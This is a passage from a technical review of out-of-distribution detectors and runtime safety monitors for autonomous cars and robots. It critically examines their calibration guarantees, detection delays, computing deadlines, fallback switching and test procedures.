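Successive frames are also correlated. A sign that enters the picture stays there for many frames, so one unusual frame makes the next more likely to be unusual. To choose the window for Deep SVDD, the researchers measured the correlation between scores at different time scales. It fell below 0.1 beyond nine frames, so they used ten consecutive frames. That finding would support taking one frame in every ten, but neighbouring frames inside a ten-frame window remain correlated. Shuffling the images before dividing them into training and calibration sets, as the 2022 paper recommends, makes the two sets resemble each other but does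 not remove the correlation in a new drive, whose frames still arrive in order from one place.

The thresholds in the table show how large the effect is. If every Mₜ were a fair bet given the earlier frames, a CUSUM threshold of 42 on natural logarithms would mean an average of at least e⁴² frames, or nearly three billion years, between false alarms. The VAE detector with that threshold raised two false alarms in about 13 minutes. For Deep SVDD with a 20-frame window and a threshold of 16, the average would be at least about 123 hours, but the detector raised one false alarm in the same 13 minutes. The researchers compensated by raising δ and τ until the false alarms stopped, which is a reasonable way to build a detector. But the resulting false-alarm rate was measured only on the test episodes, and no theorem extends it to other drives. The same objection applies to the β-VAE detector of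 Ramakrishna and colleagues, which accumulates evidence over 20 images in a similar way.

### Combining p-values under weaker assumptions

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) aims to restore a provable limit on the false-alarm rate. Its detector takes a window of 16 consecutive frames and randomly plays them at double speed, shuffles them, reverses them, reverses only the second half, or leaves them unchanged. A network trained on normal driving then predicts which of these five options was used, and its error is the nonconformity score. The network should make more mistakes on unfamiliar footage. Because the score depends on the order of the frames, it can reveal a skidding car or a camera frozen on one image, even when each frame looks normal by itself.

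The calibration is more careful than in the braking experiments. Kaur and colleagues take only one window from each calibration drive, so the calibration windows are independent if the drives are. They repeat the random choice n times, each time with a newly drawn calibration set, and combine the n p-values by Fisher's method:

p = t × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!),

where t is the product of the p-values and L = −log t. If the p-values are independent and uniform, so is the combined value in the sense that it is again uniform between 0 and 1. Flagging windows with a combined value below α would then limit the false-alarm probability to α.

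In their proof, Kaur and colleagues claim that the n p-values are independent because the transformations and the calibration sets are drawn independently. But all n scores come from the same input window. If the network does badly on a normal but unusual window, it will tend to do badly on every transformed version of it, just as the VAE does on every reconstruction of a sign. The p-values are therefore independent only for a fixed window, which is not enough for Fisher's method. Kaur and colleagues do acknowledge that the false-alarm limit applies to a single window, and that extending it to a sequence would require a fresh calibration set for every input. They warn that with a fixed set, the average false-alarm rate may exceed α.

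In their experiment on real footage of skidding cars, the average false-alarm rate followed α over five random divisions of the data. The test used values of α from 5% to 50%, far above what a car could use. The calibration also used all of the roughly 862 overlapping windows instead of one per drive.

CODiT performed well on simulated drives, with an AUROC of 0.997 for fog, 0.967 for snow and 0.989 for night. Its AUROC for skidding was 0.91 with all five options and between 0.85 and 0.88 with three. The comparison with older detectors is less dependable. The VAE detector of Cai and Koutsoukos scored 0.52 for fog in the CODiT study but 0.96 in the rerun by Yang and colleagues, who also used simulated drives with gradually thickening fog. Differences in training or test images must account for much of that gap, which a limit on false alarms does not reveal.

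Other rules for combining p-values remain valid however the values depend on one another. They give up most of the benefit of repeated evidence, as this calculation for ten equal p-values shows:

| Rule | Requires independence? | Ten values of 0.1 | Ten values of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | Yes | 0.0008 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Ten times the smallest (Bonferroni) | No | 1 | 0.1 |
| Twice the arithmetic mean | No | 0.2 | 0.02 |
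| e (2.718) times the geometric mean | No | 0.27 | 0.027 |

If the ten values are copies of one p-value of 0.1, the correct combined p-value is also 0.1, and Fisher's method overstates the evidence more than a hundredfold. The other three rules discard nearly all of the evidence if the values are independent. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends CODiT by computing a Fisher value for each sliding window of a drive. To allow for the dependence between overlapping windows, it merges these values by harmonic, arithmetic or geometric mean or by the Bonferroni method. Each Fisher value still assumes that the p-values within its window are independent, which is doubtful.

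Yang and colleagues dispense with Fisher's method altogether. Their detector stores 141 typical training images and scores each new frame by its distance from the most similar one. It then takes the harmonic mean of the last six p-values,

6 / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p₆),

and compares it with a critical value calculated for the desired false-alarm rate. The harmonic mean of identical values is that same value, so copies do not inflate the evidence. The critical value is an approximation that tolerates many kinds of dependence but not all.

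With a permitted rate of 1% per window, the detector caught all 74 heavy-rain episodes and raised no alarm in the 26 normal ones. The reported average delay of zero looks better than it should, because the researchers started counting at a rain setting of 20, some time after the rain had passed the training images' maximum of 10. With a new window at every frame, a limit of 1% per window permits 720 flagged windows an hour. The actual rate may be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee a lower rate.

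### Limits on delay and on time between false alarms

Changepoint detection assumes that the data follow one distribution until some unknown time and another afterwards. Designers try to minimise the detection delay while keeping the mean time to a false alarm above a chosen value. That mean time is closer to what a car's operator cares about than a false-alarm rate per window.

Guo and Su apply this approach to networks that forecast the movements of other vehicles. Their detector monitors the forecasting error, which becomes known once those vehicles have moved. Even in normal traffic, the errors switch between a low-error mode in routine flow and a high-error mode in dense or complicated situations. Each mode can last several steps, so the errors are not independent. Guo and Su model this with a hidden Markov model, in which the probability of the next mode depends only on the current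 one. They estimated a switching probability of 0.15 to 0.32 per step on highways and up to about 0.9 in crowded urban scenes.

The detector works on pairs of consecutive errors, which preserve information about the switching. It collects the errors in blocks of m = 50 and measures the distance D between the pairs in each block and the pairs in normal data. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two whole distributions and does not assume a particular shape for either. A CUSUM rule adds up the excess:

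Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ₋₁ + Dₖ − ζ),

with an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. Two theorems, adapted from earlier work on Markov models, describe the result:

mean time to false alarm ≥ m·e^(qb),

worst-case average delay ≤ mb/(√d − √a)² + m√d/(√d − √a).

Here q is a positive constant, d is the distance between the new and normal distributions, minus ζ, and a represents the noise in a block. Raising b increases the limit on the delay roughly in proportion but increases the time between false alarms exponentially, so false alarms can be made much rarer with fairly little added delay.

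These theorems allow for dependence between successive observations, which the conformal methods do not. An engineer still cannot get a number of false alarms per hour from them, because Guo and Su do not calculate q. The limit on the delay is meaningful only when d is larger than a, and a is at least 0.2 with blocks of 50, so there is no useful limit on the delay for a subtle shift. For W to drift downwards in normal conditions, ζ has to be somewhat larger than the average of D on normal blocks. Guo and Su set ζ equal to that average and state that W then drifts downwards, but the average drift is zero, so the time between false alarms would not grow exponentially.

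On three sets of real traffic recordings, the detector's AUROC was 0.93 for highways (0.88 for the best alternative), 0.89 for mixed urban traffic (0.82) and 0.84 for dense urban traffic (0.77). At similar mean times to a false alarm, it reduced the detection delay by 15 to 35%. The OOD cases were made by shifting recorded vehicle positions by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the forecasting error. When extreme errors were more common than the detectors assumed, its delay grew by at most 18%, while that of an ordinary CUSUM grew by up to 52%. The tables compare delays at mean times to a false alarm of about 1 or 2 but give no unit, so these times cannot be converted into false alarms per hour.

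This detector could not work directly with the braking network, because the car has no independent measurement of the distance to calculate an error from. In principle, the detector could instead take the nonconformity scores of camera frames as input, if a hidden Markov model fits them.

Adjusting the threshold during operation also removes the need for exchangeability. *Safety monitoring for learning enabled cyber physical systems* reports that adaptive conformal prediction kept its theoretical guarantees for a race car among moving obstacles, while other uncertainty estimation methods did not. Cao and Bansal's filter for robot arms uses the same idea. Such methods need regular feedback about their errors. A filter that predicts the next state gets it at every step, but a car usually cannot check whether an alarm about an unfamiliar image was false.

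### Calibrating on whole drives

A simpler option is the threshold rule that Huang and colleagues used for surgical robots. Engineers can run the complete detector, including its reconstructions, logarithms and CUSUM, on N normal drives not used for training or tuning. They then set τ from the highest value of S in each drive. Frames within a drive can depend on one another in any way, because the proof assumes only that the drives are exchangeable. The martingale no longer has to be valid, because it is used only as a score.

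This method needs many calibration drives. If all 108 normal braking episodes were reserved for calibration, the lowest possible false-alarm limit would be 1 in 109 episodes, which allows nearly five false alarms an hour at seven seconds per episode. A limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hour-long drives would require at least 999 hour-long calibration drives, from the same mixture of roads, weather and vehicles that the system will meet in use.

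## Connecting the alarm to a fallback in time

An alarm prevents a crash only if a safer controller takes over while the car still has room to stop. Cai and Koutsoukos ended each braking simulation as soon as the detector raised an alarm, so they measured how quickly it reacted but not whether the car would have stopped in time.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The usual design is the simplex arrangement, in which a learned controller drives the car in normal conditions, a simpler controller that engineers trust stands by, and a decision module chooses between them. In Ramakrishna and colleagues' CARLA car, the network and the autopilot both compute a steering value for every frame, so the fallback needs no time to start up.

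The fallback has to work in the conditions that set off the alarm. A controller that brakes by radar may cope with heavy rain, but its designers must allow for longer stopping distances on a wet road. The fallback also must not depend on the sensor that is failing, since a second network that uses the same camera gives little protection against a dirty lens. The alarm must come while the car can still avoid a crash.

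The CARLA autopilot meets the first two conditions only because it uses privileged simulator data, so the experiment tests the switch to a fallback but not a realistic fallback. Switching in time was also easy because the car moved at 0.5 m/s. The detector took an average of 12.6 frames, almost a second, to raise an alarm, and the car covered about half a metre in that time. At the starting speed in the braking experiment, it would have covered 26 m.

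In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) object that earlier work often assumes the fallback is always safe, for instance when it hands control to a human. In their example, a delivery drone loses its ability to detect obstacles. If its fallback is to land wherever it is, it may come down in a tree or on a road.

### The time budget

Suppose a car keeps its speed v until the fallback brakes with deceleration a. It stops in time only if

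v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d,

where d is the distance to the obstacle when the shift begins and t is the time from then until the brakes act. That time includes the detection delay, the computing time, the switch and the response of the brakes.

The VAE detector with ten samples per frame had an average delay of 18.65 frames, or 0.93 seconds at 20 frames a second. A car travelling at 26.9 m/s covers about 25 m in that time. If emergency braking decelerates the car at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one, it needs 45 m or 72 m to stop. A car that starts 97.56 m from the obstacle, as in the successful run, must therefore begin braking within 1.9 seconds on the dry road or 0.94 seconds on the wet one. The average detection delay alone would take up almost all of the time available on the wet road.

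The learned controller would normally have started braking before the alarm, so this calculation is pessimistic in that respect. However, it is optimistic about the delay, because some alarms come later than average. Engineers should allow for the longest plausible delay, but Cai and Koutsoukos report only averages.

The time available to detect a problem and stop can be shortest near the end of an approach. In the successful run, the car slowed by about 3.8 m/s² on average, so at 8 m/s it would have been roughly 10 m from the obstacle. If the network then misjudged the distance and the controller released the brakes, the car would travel 7.5 m during a 0.93-second delay. The fallback would need another 4 m to stop the car, even on a dry road, so the car would hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

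### Finishing before the next frame

The detector also has to keep up with the camera. The first four times below are medians on a desktop computer with a graphics card. The last two are averages on one processor core, which Ramakrishna and colleagues used to imitate a small onboard computer.

| Detector | Computing time | Time between frames |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5 samples | 18.7 ms | 50 ms |
| VAE, 10 samples | 37.4 ms | 50 ms |
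| VAE, 20 samples | 75.2 ms | 50 ms |
| Deep SVDD (hypersphere) | 2.2 ms | 50 ms |
| β-VAE, 5 selected latent variables | 74.1 ms | 76.9 ms |
| β-VAE, all 30 latent variables | 379.5 ms | 76.9 ms |

Cai and Koutsoukos say their execution times are much shorter than the time between frames, but the VAE with 20 samples takes 25 ms longer than that interval. Each sample takes about 3.7 ms, so at most 13 fit between frames. With 20 samples, the detector would have to skip every second frame. If it still needed about 18 frames of evidence, its delay would double to around 1.8 seconds.

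The hypersphere detector is much faster because it runs one encoder once per frame. Its computing time also does not depend on window length, since it can add the newest p-value and drop the oldest. With a window of 20 frames, its average delay was 13.29 frames, which would save about 7 m of travel compared with the ten-sample VAE.

The β-VAE detector leaves less than 3 ms to spare on average, so a slightly slow frame would miss the deadline. Going from five latent variables to 30 adds about 305 ms, or about 12 ms per variable, even though the encoder does the same work. Most of the detector's 74 ms therefore probably goes into calculating p-values and martingales, and faster code for these statistics would save more time than a smaller encoder.

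Designers also have to decide what the decision module does when the detector misses a deadline. If the module treats a missing answer as a sign that the input is normal, an overloaded computer can disable the protection without anyone noticing. One late answer need not trigger the fallback, but several in a row should.

### Making the detector smaller

A neural network usually stores each weight as a 32-bit number. 8-bit inference replaces it with one of 256 integers, from which the computer can recover an approximate value:

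weight ≈ scale × (integer − zero point).

Quantization converts a layer's weights from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring integers represent values about 0.008 apart. The converted weights take up a quarter of the memory, and suitable hardware can process them much faster.

Feng and colleagues tried it on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, connected to an accelerator for 8-bit arithmetic. They converted their optical-flow detector and their versions of two earlier ones:

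| Detector | Time, 32-bit | Time, 8-bit | Size, 32-bit | Size, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow | 149.4 ms | 58.3 ms | 8.7 MB | 2.4 MB |
| β-VAE | 230.5 ms | 20.6 ms | 14.3 MB | 3.7 MB |
| Reconstruction error | 346.5 ms | 492.0 ms | 101.0 MB | 25.5 MB |

Detection became slightly less accurate in all three cases. The reconstruction detector also became 42% slower, because the accelerator could not run most of the detector's decoder and had to send intermediate results back over a USB cable. The optical-flow detector sped up less than the β-VAE because calculating the optical flow still took 31.7 ms.

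To fit the optical-flow detector onto the Raspberry Pi, Feng and colleagues reduced its input from six flow estimates to one, because analysing six at a time took about half a second. In a test of unusual motion, this lowered precision from 0.792 to 0.372, so more than half of the alarms were false. Even after quantization, the detector could process only 17 frames a second.

Two other methods make the network smaller. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, which reduces storage but may not save time on a processor that still multiplies by the zeros. Distillation trains a smaller "student" network to imitate a larger one.

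Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, tested all three methods on a β-VAE detector that had to recognise unusually bright scenes for a miniature robot car. The original detector had an AUROC of 0.852 and caught 95.5% of the bright images, but it also flagged 25% of normal ones. Quantization reduced the detector from 67 MB to about 18 MB. An 8-bit version with fixed scaling factors took 56 ms per image, compared with 90 ms for one that recalculated some of the factors for every image.

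Pruning did not increase the VAE's loss until it had removed about 60% of the weights, but the AUROC fell sharply after about 50%. Training the network with 8-bit rounding gave it a higher AUROC than the original network had. The loss is therefore a poor guide to how much compression a detector can tolerate. Detection depends on whether unfamiliar images still score higher than familiar ones, and that order can stay the same even if all the scores change.

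Bansal and colleagues' combined procedure prunes half the weights, removes the layer with the largest share of zeros and trains the resulting student network. It repeats these steps until accuracy falls below a chosen limit, then prunes the last acceptable student as far as the limit allows. They report that this cut the β-VAE detector's computing time by 38% and lowered its AUROC by 1%. For an optical-flow detector, computing time fell by 20% on a GPU and 28% on a CPU, with AUROC within 5% of the original.

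These savings are useful, but the procedure needs OOD examples to check accuracy at each stage. A compressed detector might stay sensitive to brightness but lose sensitivity to a condition that nobody tested. Sensitivity can drop substantially even for a known condition, as it did for rain with Rahiminasab and colleagues' distilled encoder.

### Weighing the detector by its effect on risk

Adding a detector can make a car less safe if it takes computing time from the network it protects or causes needless braking. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, combine these effects in one measure of risk:

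R = 3 × P(missed hazard) + 1 × P(needless braking).

A missed hazard has severity 3 because it can cause a head-on collision, and needless braking has severity 1 because another car may hit the vehicle from behind. With these weights, a detector reduces risk if it prevents more than one missed hazard for every three cases of needless braking it causes.

The braking system contains YOLO, an object detector that looks for cars and pedestrians, and an OOD detector. The car brakes if either of them gives a positive result. Yuhas and Easwaran use a fault tree, which works backwards from each failure to the combinations of events that can cause it:

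- **Missed hazard:** the OOD detector raises no alarm or misses its deadline, *and* YOLO either overlooks an obstacle or misses its deadline while one is present.
- **Needless braking:** the OOD detector raises an alarm when there is no obstacle, *or* YOLO reports an obstacle that is not there.

The tree's probabilities are calculated assuming that results are independent from one frame to the next and that, when both networks finish on time, the OOD detector's result is independent of YOLO's. A component that misses its deadline discards its work, and a missed deadline does not itself make the car brake. Correct decisions carry no risk.

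If no deadlines are missed, these assumptions give

P(missed hazard) = m(1 − q),

P(needless braking) = f + q(1 − h) − fq,

where m is the share of all images in which YOLO overlooks an obstacle, f the share in which it reports a false one, h the share that contain an obstacle, and q the share that set off an OOD alarm.

The researchers tested the system on simulated city drives with artificial rain, counting rain above the 10% level as OOD. Both networks ran on a Jetson Nano, a small computer whose graphics processor had to run them one after the other. The researchers then searched for the image sizes, alarm thresholds and type of OOD detector that gave the lowest risk without using more processor time than YOLO alone.

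| Design | Deadline | YOLO image | OOD detector image | Processor use | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO alone | 250 ms (4 Hz) | 192 × 192 | None | 92.5% | 0.6337 |
| YOLO and OOD detector | 250 ms (4 Hz) | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 92.3% | 0.2104 |
| YOLO and OOD detector | 333 ms (3 Hz) | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 66.5% | 0.2735 |
| YOLO and OOD detector | 200 ms (5 Hz) | No feasible design | | | |

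The paper reports a 42.3% reduction in risk at 4 Hz, but 0.423 is the difference between the two risks, and the relative reduction is 67%. The best design gave YOLO a smaller image to leave time for the OOD detector, which supports designing the two together. A β-VAE always did better than reconstruction error, which missed too many deadlines. Even the feasible design is slow for a fast road, since a car at 26.9 m/s moves 6.7 m between decisions at 4 Hz.

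The 67% figure is weak evidence for OOD detection because of the independence assumptions. The formulas depend only on how often the detector raises an alarm, not on whether the alarms coincide with YOLO's errors, so a device that braked at random equally often would get the same score.

Suppose that 20% of images contain an obstacle, and that YOLO overlooks one in 5% of all images and reports a false one in 2%. The risk without a detector is 3 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17. If a detector raises an alarm in 10% of images, independently of YOLO's errors, the formulas give a risk of 0.233, which is higher than without the detector. But if its alarms catch four fifths of the overlooked obstacles and the rest fall on images that YOLO correctly judged empty, the risk is 3 × 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.11. Engineers should therefore count how often both networks fail on the same labelled image, instead of multiplying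 their separate failure rates.

They should also compare the result with a car that brakes at every frame. Its risk is 1 − h, which is below 0.2104 if more than 79% of the test images contain an obstacle. The paper does not report that percentage.

The printed formulas have two further problems. The one for YOLO alone counts every missed deadline as a missed hazard, even when there is no obstacle. The one for the combined system should multiply YOLO's overlooked obstacles by the chance that the OOD detector raises no alarm, but it uses the difference between that chance overall and the chance when YOLO misses its deadline. If missing the deadline has little effect on the alarm, this difference is close to zero, and overlooked obstacles add almost nothing to the calculated risk. If the researchers calculated their results this way, the true reduction in risk is probably smaller.

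Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that it is also unrealistic to assume errors are independent over time. In a rainstorm, YOLO may miss the same car in many consecutive frames, which is far more dangerous than the same number of errors scattered over an hour.

### Alarms on a predicted breach of a safety requirement

A car can avoid many needless fallbacks if its alarm depends on approaching danger instead of novelty. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. Changing the pole's mass made its movements very unlike those in training, but the learned controller usually kept it upright. An OOD alarm would have correctly detected the novelty but would not have made the system safer.

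Their monitor predicts the next five states of the system and checks them against a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. The result is a robustness value, which is positive when the system meets the requirement and larger when it does so with more room to spare. For avoiding collisions, it is

ρ = min over the next five steps of (distance to the nearest obstacle − c),

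where c is the smallest permitted distance. If a small race car must stay 0.3 m from the walls and its smallest predicted distance is 0.35 m, the predicted robustness is 0.05 m.

The prediction may be too optimistic, so the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted robustness is below a margin C. It sets C from its recent errors using adaptive conformal prediction, the same kind of adjustment that Cao and Bansal use in their filter for robot arms. If C is 0.1 m, the example above triggers an alarm.

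Lin and colleagues also retrain the predictor. They save recordings on which it made large errors, group similar ones and train an additional predictor for each group. At run time, the monitor chooses the predictor whose training data best match the current movements. The table gives recall (the share of breaches caught), followed by precision.

| Change from training | Prediction alone | With adaptive margin | With margin and retraining |
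|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 21 lidar rays missing | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| Strong lidar noise | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Up to five other cars instead of one | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

With retraining, alarms came on average more than 4.7 steps before the breach, out of a possible five. But retraining requires earlier recordings of the changed conditions. The middle column better represents a first encounter with such conditions, and in those results the monitor missed 44% of breaches when lidar rays were missing.

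The guarantee holds for any change in the data, but it limits only the average failure rate over time. With the researchers' settings, the margin can fail in at most a fraction 0.1 + 21/T of T steps. This allows failures in up to 20.5% of 200 steps, and those failures could cluster at a sharp corner.

The monitor also assumes error-free knowledge of the vehicle's state, the map and the obstacles, which is a more serious limit for the braking car. If the braking network overestimated the distance by 11 m in heavy rain, the monitor would overestimate the robustness by the same amount and might not raise an alarm. A car that predicts breaches from camera estimates therefore still needs an OOD detector to check those estimates.

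*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the state directly. An encoder compresses recent images into a latent vector, from which the monitor estimates robustness values for simple conditions, such as "the road ahead was clear throughout the last 16 steps". These estimates form a semantic representation, in which every number has a stated meaning. The main test used seven measured quantities, five time windows and two kinds of condition ("always" and "at least once"), giving 70 values.

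Engineers can combine the conditions into new requirements without retraining. The robustness value of two conditions joined by "and" is the smaller of their values, and with "or" it is the larger. Neither operation can magnify an error, so one calibrated margin covers every combination. If the estimated values are 2.0 m for the space ahead and 1.4 m for the space on the left, and the margin is 0.5 m, the monitor can certify that both conditions hold with at least 0.9 m to spare.

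In a simulated crossing with pedestrians, the monitor certified 87.4% of the moments when the road ahead really had been clear for 16 steps. A simpler monitor that estimated only the current values and stored them certified 60.0%, because its margin had to allow for the worst error in its stored history. For two-step windows, the simpler monitor had the smaller margin.

Hoxha and colleagues also used recordings of real traffic from Waymo, drawn as small overhead pictures instead of camera images. One requirement held 96% of the time. The monitor wrongly certified 31.9% of the moments when the requirement was violated, but it still met its overall guarantee of at most 10% errors because violations were rare. Calibrating on the largest error in each episode removed the false certificates, but the monitor then certified only 52.0% of all moments.

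This monitor checks what has happened so far and does not forecast a breach. Engineers could get an earlier warning by choosing a stricter requirement, for example that the gap ahead must always exceed the current stopping distance. The guarantee requires new episodes to be exchangeable with the calibration episodes, and unfamiliar weather would violate that assumption.

### Graded responses and switching back

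A full emergency stop is a drastic response to weak evidence, so the decision module can use two thresholds on the same accumulated score, reducing speed at the lower one and switching to the fallback at the higher one. Slowing from 26.9 to 20 m/s cuts the stopping distance on the wet road from 72 to 40 m and the distance covered during a 0.93-second delay from 25 to 19 m. The vehicle loses only a little time if the alarm at the lower threshold is false. Pomerleau's vehicle already adjusted its speed in a similar way.

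A detector that identifies the cause allows a more specific response, but the cause indicators in the β-VAE study were unreliable on a new road. It is safer to start with a response that helps whatever the cause, and to switch sensors only when the replacement gives plausible measurements.

The system needs a separate rule for returning control to the learned controller. Cai and Koutsoukos note that the CUSUM total is usually reset to zero after an alarm. If the decision module checked only whether the total was above the threshold, it would return control one frame later, while the heavy rain continued. The failing network would then drive until the total reached the threshold again. Without the reset, an uncapped total could grow so large during a long storm that it would take many minutes to fall below the threshold.

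Ramakrishna and colleagues tested a second signal that could help. It compares the average divergence over the last 20 images with earlier values to detect changes within a drive. When they raised the brightness for 20 seconds and then lowered it, the signal detected both changes after about 11 frames, or just under a second. But the signal cannot show that the new conditions are familiar, so the OOD score has to confirm that.

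A cautious rule would return control only after the score had stayed below a lower threshold for several seconds and the network's estimates agreed with the fallback's sensors. It would also require the vehicle to be in a position that the learned controller can handle. After an emergency stop, a car may be at an angle to the lane, with a view of the road that its training data never included. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable because returning control too early can cause the crash that the alarm was meant to prevent.

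### Planning so that a safe fallback always exists

Sinha and colleagues build the fallback into the normal driving plan. In one of their examples, an aircraft taxis along a runway using a network trained on images from clear mornings. Rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 simulated runs. The network's position estimates immediately became unreliable, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

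Their method requires a fallback measurement that stays accurate when perception fails, such as a reading from a motion sensor. It also requires a recovery set, which is a set of states where the vehicle can remain safe using that measurement alone. Formally, X is a recovery set if

f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ X for every state x in X and every permitted disturbance w,

where g(x) is the fallback measurement, π chooses an action from it, and f gives the next state. A drone resting on open ground is in a recovery set, because doing nothing keeps it there without an obstacle detector.

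At each step, the controller makes a task plan and a fallback plan, which reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps using only the fallback measurement. It changes the task plan only as much as needed to keep the fallback plan possible. A drone might take a slightly longer route past fields where it could land. If the alarm goes off, the vehicle switches to the fallback plan. The latent safety filters for robots also keep a safe option available, but they compute it inside a learned world model.

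Both plans must allow for ordinary perception errors up to a chosen bound. A larger bound makes the vehicle drive more cautiously, while a smaller one makes it switch to the fallback more often. Sinha and colleagues use conformal calibration to set the OOD threshold so that the alarm catches errors beyond the bound with a chosen probability over a whole run. This guarantee holds even if the OOD score is poor, but a poor score causes more false alarms. Calibration requires some trial runs in the new conditions, such as European runways for an aircraft trained on American ones, but far fewer images than retraining.

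In the braking example, the recovery set could be "standing still before the obstacle", and the fallback could brake without using the camera. The planner would keep the car slow enough to stop even after the full detection delay. On the wet road at 26.9 m/s, the delay and the braking together take about 97.4 m. Adding 1 m for ordinary errors in the distance estimate brings the total to 98.4 m, slightly more than the 97.56 m available, so the car would have to approach more slowly. On a busy motorway, standing still may not be safe, and the car would need a recovery set that it can reach without the camera and where it can stay out of traffic.

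## Testing the detector before it may gate decisions

Even a well-designed fallback helps only if the detector raises an alarm when it should. Before engineers let an alarm override the learned controller, they need to know how often the detector is wrong and what the consequences are.

### The test procedure

Engineers first fix the detector's encoder weights, score, calibration set, rule for combining frames, threshold and response to a missed deadline. They also write down which results would count as a pass. If they later change any setting, they have a different detector and need new episodes to test it.

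*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) followed this procedure with a small simulated car in crossing traffic. Its monitor measures how hard the car's planning controller has to work to keep clear of other vehicles, and does not use a latent space. The researchers used 100 scenarios to check their equipment and 500 others to set the thresholds. They did not look at another 2,000 until every threshold was final. They also stated in advance the lowest success rate they would accept.

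The frozen detector then runs on normal episodes that were not used to design it. This measures its real false-alarm rate, which can be far from the intended one. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) set the thresholds of several robot monitors to flag 5% of successful runs. A simple monitor that raises an alarm when a robot arm stops making progress flagged 7.25% of new successful runs. A monitor that reads the policy's internal activations flagged 26.5% of successful runs on tasks held out from its training. The two monitors work differently, so the unfamiliar tasks may not explain the whole difference between these rates.

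The team should next test the detector on shifts it did not use in design, each at several strengths. A team that tuned the braking detector on rain could test it on fog and low sun, from barely visible to severe. At each strength it should record the alarm rate and the perception network's error, because the alarm rate ought to rise before the error becomes dangerous. Chahine and colleagues reran their 2,000 scenarios under eleven changed conditions without adjusting any threshold. When measurements arrived 100 milliseconds late, the number of crashes that braking could have prevented rose from 309 to 969. The share of these that their monitor detected in time when none of 15 distance-based detectors did fell from 27.5% to 19.8%.

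The fourth step tests the detector in closed loop, with the fallback connected. Each episode should run without the detector, with it, and with the fallback triggered at random times as often as the detector triggers it. The random runs are needed because extra braking prevents some crashes regardless of what triggers it. Chahine and colleagues replayed the 85 crashes that only their monitor had flagged in time, with full braking from the alarm onwards, and the car avoided 82. They had not yet compared this with braking at other times, so it is unclear how much of the success depends on the alarm's timing.

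Finally, the detector runs on the real machine, recording alarms without acting on them. The learned emergency-braking system in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) spent its first 10 million km in this "shadow mode". Experts reviewed every time it would have braked, and a second check followed each review. This procedure finds false alarms but not missed events, which leave no alarm to review. Engineers should therefore also inspect a random sample of stretches without alarms and every time the driver braked hard.

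### What each measure shows and hides

| Measure | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| False positives at 95% detection | How well the scores separate normal from OOD inputs at one demanding setting | Whether engineers could find that threshold without the OOD data, and anything about timing |
| Alarms per hour | How often the detector would disturb a journey | Whether the alarms cluster on one kind of road, and whether any were justified |
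| Misses per event | How often a whole storm or obstacle passes without an alarm | Alarms that came too late, and how easy the events were |
| Detection delay | How much of the stopping distance the detector uses up | The slowest cases, if the report gives only an average, and events with no alarm at all |
| Wrong predictions rejected | Whether alarms coincide with the network's errors | How many correct predictions the detector also rejected, and whether the errors mattered |
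| Accidents avoided | The combined effect of detector and fallback | How much of the benefit comes from braking more often |

The first measure has two opposite meanings, depending on which inputs count as positive. In fault detection, OOD inputs are usually positive, so the measure is the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD ones. Much of the image literature treats in-distribution images as positive. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. That share is a miss rate, measured at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%.

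For networks that draw boxes around objects, this measure and AUROC can both miss the worst failures. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that they score only the boxes the network produces. If the network draws no box around an unknown object, that object does not count against the detector. A test for a car therefore has to start from a list of the objects that were on the road.

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as a level of safety. A system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%.

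### When OOD frames are rare

Suppose a detector flags 95% of OOD frames and 5% of normal ones, and one frame in 10,000 is OOD. A million frames then contain 100 OOD frames, of which the detector flags 95, and 999,900 normal frames, of which it flags 49,995. Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged frames, or about 0.2%, are OOD. On a test set with equal numbers of OOD and normal frames, 95% of the same detector's flagged frames would be OOD.

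OOD frames usually come in groups, so counting events is more useful than counting frames. At 20 frames a second, a million frames are about 14 hours of driving, and the 100 OOD frames might form a single five-second event. If the detector has a 95% chance of catching that event and raises one false alarm an hour, about 6% of its alarms are real. If it raises only one false alarm per 1,000 hours, about 99% of its alarms are real.

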